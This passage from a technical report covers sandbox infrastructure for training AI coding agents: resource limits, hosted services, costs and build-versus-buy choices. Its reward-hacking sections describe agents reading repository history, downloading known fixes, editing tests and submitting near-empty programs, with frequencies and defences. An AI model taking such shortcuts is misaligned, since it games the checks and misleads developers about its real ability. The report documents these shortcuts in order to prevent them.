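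The models with the new process solved 46.11% of attempts on average, compared with 48.44% for the originals, a difference of 2.33 percentage points. They did worse in five pairs and tied in the sixth. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.43 to 4.22 points worse. A second test, which swapped the labels within pairs, gave a p-value of 0.0625. This is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, but it is the lowest value the test could give with five pairs that differed.

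The researchers made all the changes at once, so the result doesn't show whether any particular change was harmful. The task check removed three training tasks, which had supplied 2.5% of the graded attempts in the original runs. The new process also used the small, slowly refilled pool described earlier, whose delays may have changed which attempts reached the learner first.

Small differences between agents' scores may also be noise. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified and found that a single-run score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was chosen. Averaging over eight attempts and six pairs reduces this noise, but explaining the drop would require another study that changes one part at a time. Until then, the case for task checks is that they prevent wrong rewards, not that they have been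 shown to improve learning.

### How resource limits change the score

CPU and memory limits can affect more than the few correct fixes in Yan and colleagues' test, because agents also need resources while they work. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (Gian Segato, February 2026) describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends CPU and memory levels for each task. Anthropic had noticed that its scores differed from those on the public leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors.

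The cause was how Anthropic's cluster enforced the recommendations. A container system can guarantee a container one amount of resources and set a higher amount as its limit. The cluster used the recommended amount for both, so even a brief jump in memory use could kill a container. Segato's experiment compared six settings, from this strict limit to no limit, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks.

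| Limit | Infrastructure errors | Change in score from the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No significant change |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 percentage points |

Up to three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes. The score hardly changed, because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose faster than errors fell. Agents could use approaches that needed more memory, such as installing large libraries, which made the task easier.

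SWE-bench tasks need fewer resources, and the effect was smaller. Raising the available memory to five times the original amount increased the score by 1.54 points, with ten attempts at each of 227 problems.

Anthropic recommends setting the guaranteed amount and the limit separately, far enough apart to prevent accidental crashes but not so far that the score changes. It also recommends being skeptical of leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the setups match. The experiment tested a finished model, but limits probably matter in training too, where a tight limit would reward agents for using less memory. *Sandman* sets the guaranteed amount and the limit to the same value, as Anthropic's cluster did.

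### Agents that find the answer elsewhere

An agent can also earn a reward without solving the task. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in a way the designers did not intend. DeepSeek's agents did this by searching for answers inside and outside their sandboxes. Huang and colleagues found that checking the final result could not reliably distinguish such attempts from honest ones.

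They acknowledge that DSec's limits on files, internal connections and network destinations address only part of the problem, so they also monitor agents for new kinds of misbehavior.

*LEGO-RL* measured several problems before adding protections. The first three rows of the table are shortcuts that agents took, and the last three are environment faults that made the reward independent of the agent's work.

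| Problem | How often | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the repository's history | 4.6–20.5% | Hide the history until grading |
| Agent downloads the known fix | 1.9% | Enforce network rules from a separate container that the agent cannot modify |
| Agent edits the tests | 2.4–19.4% | Withhold the official tests until grading and undo changes to test files |
| Grader applies the known fix itself | 2.5% | Find and remove the affected tasks |
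| Grading needs the network | Not measured | Include the necessary software in the image |
| Repository is only partly built | Not measured | Report a setup failure instead of a zero |

These shortcuts can account for a large part of a model's score. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes tests by Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. When Cursor hid repository history and blocked internet access except for package downloads, Claude Opus 4.8's score on SWE-Bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 changed by less than a point. Some of the drop may have come from losing legitimate uses of the internet. But Cursor had an AI auditor read the Opus 4.8 transcripts, and it judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved the known fix.

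### Why stronger isolation does not solve this

Stronger isolation keeps an agent away from the host, but the agent can often find the answer to its task without escaping the sandbox. If the repository's history contains the fix, the agent can read it as easily in a microVM as in a container. It can also download the fix if the network rules allow access to a site that has it.

Zarov and colleagues ran their sandboxes under gVisor and still found 60 environments that gave agents some form of the reference answer. Most of these leaks came through feedback, error messages and other output from the environment. The team considered relying on stronger isolation while a submitted program runs, but rejected it because isolation only limits what a program can do, and a program that already contains copied answers needs no forbidden access.

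Some developers keep reference answers on a server outside the sandbox and add hidden tests only when grading begins. They also check from outside the sandbox whether the agent has changed its tools or the files used for grading. Isolation still matters because it protects that server and keeps agents from changing one another's grades.

Agents often find another way to get the solution when one is blocked. After the team removed later changes from the repositories' histories, 24 of 66 attempts in one audit obtained the project's code or the fix from the internet. Those attempts scored 0.58 on average, and the rest scored 0.05. The team then added task-specific network rules, because even an approved package service may carry a later version of the same project.

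Even without a leaked answer, a program that gave the same response every time, or otherwise did almost nothing useful, could earn much of the available score in 16 environments. The team changed the scoring so that such programs get close to zero. This change extends *Sandman*'s empty-patch check to tasks with partial credit.

The team found many of these problems only by reading what agents did during training. It audited at least tens of thousands of attempts every one to three days and eventually made 305 fixes. The protections also caused errors, such as blocking legitimate programs, so the team tested them on real rollouts before letting them change rewards.

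## Hosted services and open-source tools

A project can rent sandboxes from a hosted service or install existing software on its own machines, rather than build everything itself. With a hosted service, another company runs the machines, and the customer's program creates sandboxes and sends them commands over the internet.

### The hosted services compared

These products change quickly, so each entry in the table has a date. The table draws mainly on the makers' own descriptions: E2B's *The AI Agent Cloud*, Daytona's *Isolation* and *Persistence*, and Modal's *Best Sandbox Runtimes for RL Training Code LLMs in 2026*, a guide that puts Modal first. Northflank, a competitor, is the source for Modal's self-hosting and snapshot entries and Vercel's self-hosting and GPU entries.

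| Service | Isolation | Saving and copying | GPUs | License and self-hosting | What it charges for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B (November 2026) | Firecracker microVM | Disk, or disk and memory; up to 100 copies of a saved state | No | Apache 2.0; also runs in the customer's cloud account or on one machine | CPU and memory allocated while running |
| Daytona (December 2026) | Container or virtual machine, depending on the type of sandbox | Disk for containers; disk and memory for virtual machines | Yes, in containers | Closed source; also runs on the customer's machines | CPU, memory and disk reserved |
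| Modal (2026) | gVisor or virtual machine | Snapshots | Yes | Runs only on Modal | CPU and memory requested or used, whichever is greater |
| Vercel Sandbox (spring 2026) | Firecracker microVM | Disk; can copy a sandbox | No | Runs only on Vercel | CPU while active, plus allocated memory |

Northflank also describes Sprites, from the cloud company Fly.io, as Firecracker microVMs that keep their disks, have no GPUs and run only on Fly.io's machines. Beam, another competitor, says Cloudflare's sandboxes use microVMs too. Developers control these sandboxes through a TypeScript library on Cloudflare's platform, so the sandboxes mostly suit companies that already use that platform.

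Several services give sandboxes open internet access by default. Modal's sandboxes and those of Daytona's larger accounts can connect to any public address. Customers can block all outbound traffic or allow only chosen destinations, but Daytona guarantees a complete block only on its two higher account tiers. On the lower tiers, package registries may stay reachable, which could let agents in training find known fixes.

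E2B and Daytona can both keep passwords outside the sandbox, using proxies like those described earlier.

### Which kernel a Daytona sandbox uses

Published descriptions disagree about Daytona's isolation. The introduction to its public code (Daytona, 2026) promised sandboxes with "a dedicated kernel", and Nexithon Technologies' *Daytona's $1B Bet* (2026) describes the product as a virtual machine. Daytona's current documentation lists a separate kernel only for its Linux and Windows virtual machines. Its other sandboxes are containers with their own namespaces and resource limits, and Beam identifies containers as the default. GPU sandboxes are containers too, but each has exclusive use of its GPU.

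On Daytona, a customer who wants a private kernel for running untrusted code has to request a virtual machine. Daytona can also pause or copy a virtual machine while its programs are running. A container loses the contents of its memory whenever it stops, and Daytona deletes a GPU sandbox when it stops.

Northflank lists only gVisor for Modal, but Modal now offers virtual machines too. Since one company may sell several types of sandbox with different isolation boundaries, buyers should ask about the type they plan to use.

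### Open code and closed code

Daytona's production code was public until June 11, 2026, when the company announced that it would close the code because AI systems can now search public repositories for exploitable flaws (Daytona, 2026). The old version remains available under the AGPL-3.0 license, but Daytona no longer maintains it, so anyone who chose Daytona because it was open source now has a copy that gets no more fixes (Helix, *Self-Hosted E2B Alternatives*).

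E2B, by contrast, publishes its runtime under the permissive Apache 2.0 license and presents this as a security advantage, because a customer's security team can read the code before approving it.

Daytona's concern is reasonable after a year in which researchers found so many kernel flaws. But closing the source hides only the code Daytona wrote, and its containers still depend on Linux, whose code anyone can search. Anthropic's experience with its own proxy suggests that such custom code is often the weakest part. Hiding it may therefore slow attackers down, but it also prevents customers from checking it.

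### Software for the operator's own machines

The first five tools in this table are open source. Yan and colleagues compared three of them with Amazon's *Sandman* in the burst tests described earlier.

| Tool | Isolation | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| agent-sandbox | Whatever the cluster uses for containers, such as runc or gVisor | Kubernetes clusters |
| OpenSandbox | Containers | Kubernetes clusters |
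| CubeSandbox | MicroVMs restored from snapshots | Servers with hardware virtualization |
| AgentENV | Firecracker microVMs with disk and memory snapshots | Servers with hardware virtualization |
| microsandbox | MicroVMs | Linux, macOS and Windows computers, or its maker's cloud |
| Docker Sandboxes | MicroVMs | Developers' computers, or Docker's cloud |

Agent-sandbox manages sandboxes but doesn't provide its own isolation, so two companies that use it may have very different protection. Google sells a managed version, GKE Agent Sandbox. *GKE Agent Sandbox Cuts RL Cold-Starts to Seconds* (Cross, 2026) reports that the French AI company Mistral uses it in production. The service's Python library lets researchers set up environments without writing Kubernetes configuration files.

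E2B's software can also run on a customer's own servers, but the customer then has to operate the cluster. For smaller jobs, E2B offers a package that puts the control plane, storage and Firecracker sandboxes on one Linux machine.

The last two tools in the table started on developers' own computers. microsandbox's *open-source microVM sandboxes for AI agents* advertises a microVM that starts with one command, without root access or a background service. The same code can later create sandboxes in the company's cloud. By default, a microsandbox can reach the public internet but not private networks or the cloud metadata service.

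Docker's *Isolation layers* lists five barriers in Docker Sandboxes: the virtual machine, network rules, a separate Docker Engine, control over shared folders, and a proxy for passwords. The separate engine lets an agent start containers without access to the host's Docker. The usual start command shares the current folder with the agent, so the agent can still damage the files in it.

### Running one agent on several systems

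SWE-ReX, from the developers of the coding agent SWE-agent, lets the same agent use different kinds of sandbox. When the agent sends a command, SWE-ReX runs it in a shell session inside the sandbox, detects when the command has finished, and returns the output and exit code. It can keep several sessions open at once, including interactive programs such as debuggers.

SWE-agent's *SWE-ReX* lists local Docker, Amazon's Fargate container service and Modal as places to run agent sessions. Its support for Daytona is unfinished. A developer can test an agent on a laptop and then run a hundred copies on a hosted service by changing the deployment settings.

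Harbor works with whole tasks, each containing the agent's instructions, an image definition and tests. It creates the sandbox, starts the agent and then runs the tests. InfiX AI used Harbor with E2B, but the same tasks could run in local Docker containers.

A shared interface works best for operations that every sandbox supports, such as running a command or copying a file. An agent that relies on E2B to copy a running sandbox can't switch to Daytona's containers, which lack that feature.

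Even ordinary commands can behave differently between systems. Daytona warns that the Linux commands nproc and free, which report processors and memory, show the host's values instead of the sandbox's limits. A build tool that starts one worker per processor could therefore start dozens of workers in a sandbox limited to two processors, and run out of memory. After changing systems, an operator should repeat the task checks described earlier.

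### Speed claims

Daytona's chief executive, Ivan Burazin, says the company can set up a sandbox in 60 milliseconds. He told Kahn (2026), in *Daytona, a startup building the ‘agentic cloud,’ valued at $1 billion*, that Daytona stores snapshots on its servers' drives in advance, then attaches a processor and memory when a customer needs a sandbox. *‘There will be a CPU crunch’* (Dina, 2026) reports his claim that Daytona is at least 36% faster than Kubernetes for training jobs. The study by Graviet and colleagues also found hosted sandboxes fastest, but they all work for Daytona.

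Modal says it has created more than a million sandboxes in under a minute. In Google's own tests of GKE Agent Sandbox, the time until the first command was 1 to 9 seconds, down from a range of 45 to 85 seconds. A pool of ready sandboxes cut the longest wait from 7.5 minutes to under 10 seconds.

These are all the vendors' own claims, and they measure different things. Google timed the wait for a first command, while Modal counted sandboxes created. The size of Google's improvement also depends on how slow its baseline was.

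A neutral test is hard to run at this scale. ComputeSDK, which offers one programming interface to many sandbox services, tests them daily with up to a few hundred sandboxes. *What 100,000 concurrent sandboxes has taught us so far* (Snelling, 2026) describes an attempt by ComputeSDK's founder to create 10,000 sandboxes from a single machine. The results mostly reflected the limits of that machine's network connection and software, and Snelling had to redesign and postpone a planned test of 100,000.

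A buyer who tests a service for large bursts should therefore send requests from several machines, using the project's own images.

### Investment and demand

On October 20, 2026, Daytona announced a $60 million funding round that valued it at $1 billion. FirstMark led the round, and about $50 million came from existing investors. Daytona has about 30 employees. It says its annualized revenue grew 25-fold between January and September, but it hasn't disclosed how much revenue it has.

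About 70% of its revenue comes from post-training, Burazin told Dina. There, AI companies and their data suppliers run agents in sandboxes to train and test models. The rest comes from companies whose agents do work for users. The split may be very different at other sandbox providers. Many of the customers that E2B names, such as Manus and Lindy, build agents for users.

Demand from users could grow quickly if every conversation gets its own computer, as Burazin says happens with Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September. Burazin, who sells sandboxes, made a rough estimate that Muse would need $2.8 billion worth of them to serve 100 million users, or $28 per user.

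Other investors have also put money into this market:

- Modal raised $355 million in May at a valuation of $4.65 billion, according to Nexithon Technologies. Modal also rents GPUs for training and running models, so sandboxes account for only part of that value.
- Runta raised $20 million in a first round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, as Dina (2026), in *a16z leads a $20M seed in AI agent startup Runta*, reports. It combines isolated environments with limits on what agents can do and spend. The Information reported a valuation above $100 million.
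- The company behind microsandbox joined the fall 2026 group of the startup investor Y Combinator.

Baseten, which runs AI models for other companies, bought the sandbox company Blaxel instead of building its own product. The large cloud providers could also take business from the specialists. Burazin concedes that they could match Daytona but argues that they would have to rebuild much of their infrastructure to do so.

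### What 100,000 sandbox-hours cost

Suppose a project needs 100,000 hours of sandbox time, with 2 virtual CPUs and 4 gigabytes of memory per sandbox. E2B's *How do I calculate the price of a sandbox?* and Daytona's *Build for free, pay as you scale* give identical rates of 5.04 cents per virtual CPU and 1.62 cents per gigabyte of memory for each hour. One sandbox therefore costs 16.56 cents an hour:

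2 × $0.0504 + 4 × $0.0162 = $0.1656

The alternative is to rent the Amazon server described earlier, with 96 virtual CPUs and 192 gigabytes of memory, for $4.75 an hour. It can hold 42 such sandboxes without overcommit, which comes to 11.3 cents per sandbox per hour when the server is full.

Vercel's price depends on how busy the sandbox is, because it charges 12.8 cents per hour of active CPU time. The sandboxes in Yan and colleagues' sample used about 10.5% of their CPU. Vercel listed memory at 4.24 cents per gigabyte-hour in March 2026, but a copy of the price list from May shows half that.

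| Option | Cost of 100,000 sandbox-hours |
|---|---|
| E2B or Daytona | $16,560 |
| Vercel, March memory price | $19,650 |
| Vercel, May memory price | $11,170 |
| Rented servers, always full | $11,310 |
| Rented servers, half full on average | $22,620 |

The rented servers are cheaper than E2B or Daytona only if they stay more than about 68% full. That is difficult when demand comes in bursts, because servers sit empty between bursts and the operator still pays for them. The comparison leaves out data transfer, subscription fees, volume discounts and the wages of the people who run the servers.

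Those wages matter a lot for a small project. Nexithon Technologies calculates that running 1,000 sandboxes continuously costs about $119,000 a month at Daytona's list price. Twenty-four of the rented servers could hold them for about $82,000 a month. The $37,000 difference might pay for one or two engineers, so at this size a company would save little by running its own system.

Operators who run their own servers can cut costs by overcommitting them, which means allocating more CPU and memory to sandboxes than the servers have. An operator that can safely fit twice as many sandboxes on its servers halves its cost per sandbox. E2B charges customers for all the CPU and memory they allocate, even when idle. Modal passes on part of the saving by letting customers request a small amount of memory and pay for more only when a program uses it.

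### When to buy and when to build

Amazon's training team started with Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter, a managed Amazon service. The team stopped using it because it offered only one sandbox size, with 2 virtual CPUs, 8 gigabytes of memory and 10 gigabytes of disk, and didn't accept custom images, which software-repair tasks need.

The default limits were also too low. The service allowed 1,000 sessions at once, but one later group of training runs had up to 1,728 unfinished rollouts at a time. It accepted only 30 requests per second to start, stop or use a session. The team got higher limits for starting and using sessions, but the bursts of stop requests described earlier still caused timeouts.

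Yan and colleagues didn't test other hosted services, and some now meet these requirements. E2B accepts custom images and sizes, and its $150-a-month plan allows 100 sandboxes at once, expandable to 1,100. Customers who spend at least $3,000 a month can run tens of thousands. One such customer, the financial AI company Rogo, runs 10,000 to 15,000 at a time.

Limits on how fast a customer can create sandboxes may matter more than limits on how many can run at once. In spring 2026, Vercel allowed 2,000 sandboxes at once, but its standard paid plan let customers add only 200 virtual CPUs per minute. At 2 CPUs each, 2,000 sandboxes would take 20 minutes to create, so a training job would spend much of its first batch waiting.

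Building its own sandbox system gave Amazon's team control over images, sizes and network rules, but it took a lot of work. The team documented 41 operational problems and their fixes. Production runs on the system created 3.13 million sandboxes in two weeks, or about 224,000 a day. The team plans to release the main components as open-source software, which would make similar systems easier to build.

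Some companies have moved in the other direction, from their own platforms to Daytona. Nexithon Technologies reports that AfterQuery replaced its own Kubernetes cluster with Daytona in a day. Writer ran its own platform until it passed 20,000 sandboxes a day, then created 300,000 in one month on Daytona. The move suggests that Writer preferred to stop maintaining its own platform. It doesn't show that Daytona handled a larger load, because 300,000 a month averages about 10,000 a day.

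DeepSeek's DSec is the clearest case for building a sandbox system instead of renting one. If each of its 3 million daily sandboxes had 2 virtual CPUs and 4 gigabytes of memory and ran for 15 minutes, they would cost about $124,000 a day, or $45 million a year, at E2B's or Daytona's list price. Discounts and short function calls could reduce that considerably. But DSec runs its sandboxes on about 160 machines, because Huang and colleagues can overcommit them heavily and adapt the kernel, storage and scheduler to DeepSeek's own jobs. Few companies have enough demand, or enough engineers with those skills, to do the same.

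A middle option is to run the sandboxes on the customer's machines while the service company supplies the control plane. Daytona's *Bring Your Own Compute (BYOC)* sets no limit on how many sandboxes can run at once on those machines. E2B offers a similar arrangement and operates the cluster inside the customer's cloud account. Agents' commands and files bypass E2B's cloud, but usage measurements and control requests still reach it. This option suits a company that has private source code and doesn't want to maintain a control plane, though the company still depends on the service company to start sandboxes.

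For most new projects, renting is the better first step if the service accepts custom images and can create sandboxes fast enough for a full batch. A company whose Kubernetes cluster already has spare CPU machines could instead start with agent-sandbox, adding retries and a limit on how fast it sends requests. Building a sandbox system is worthwhile when demand is steady enough to keep servers full, when overcommit would save more than the engineers cost, or when no service supports the isolation or network rules the tasks require.
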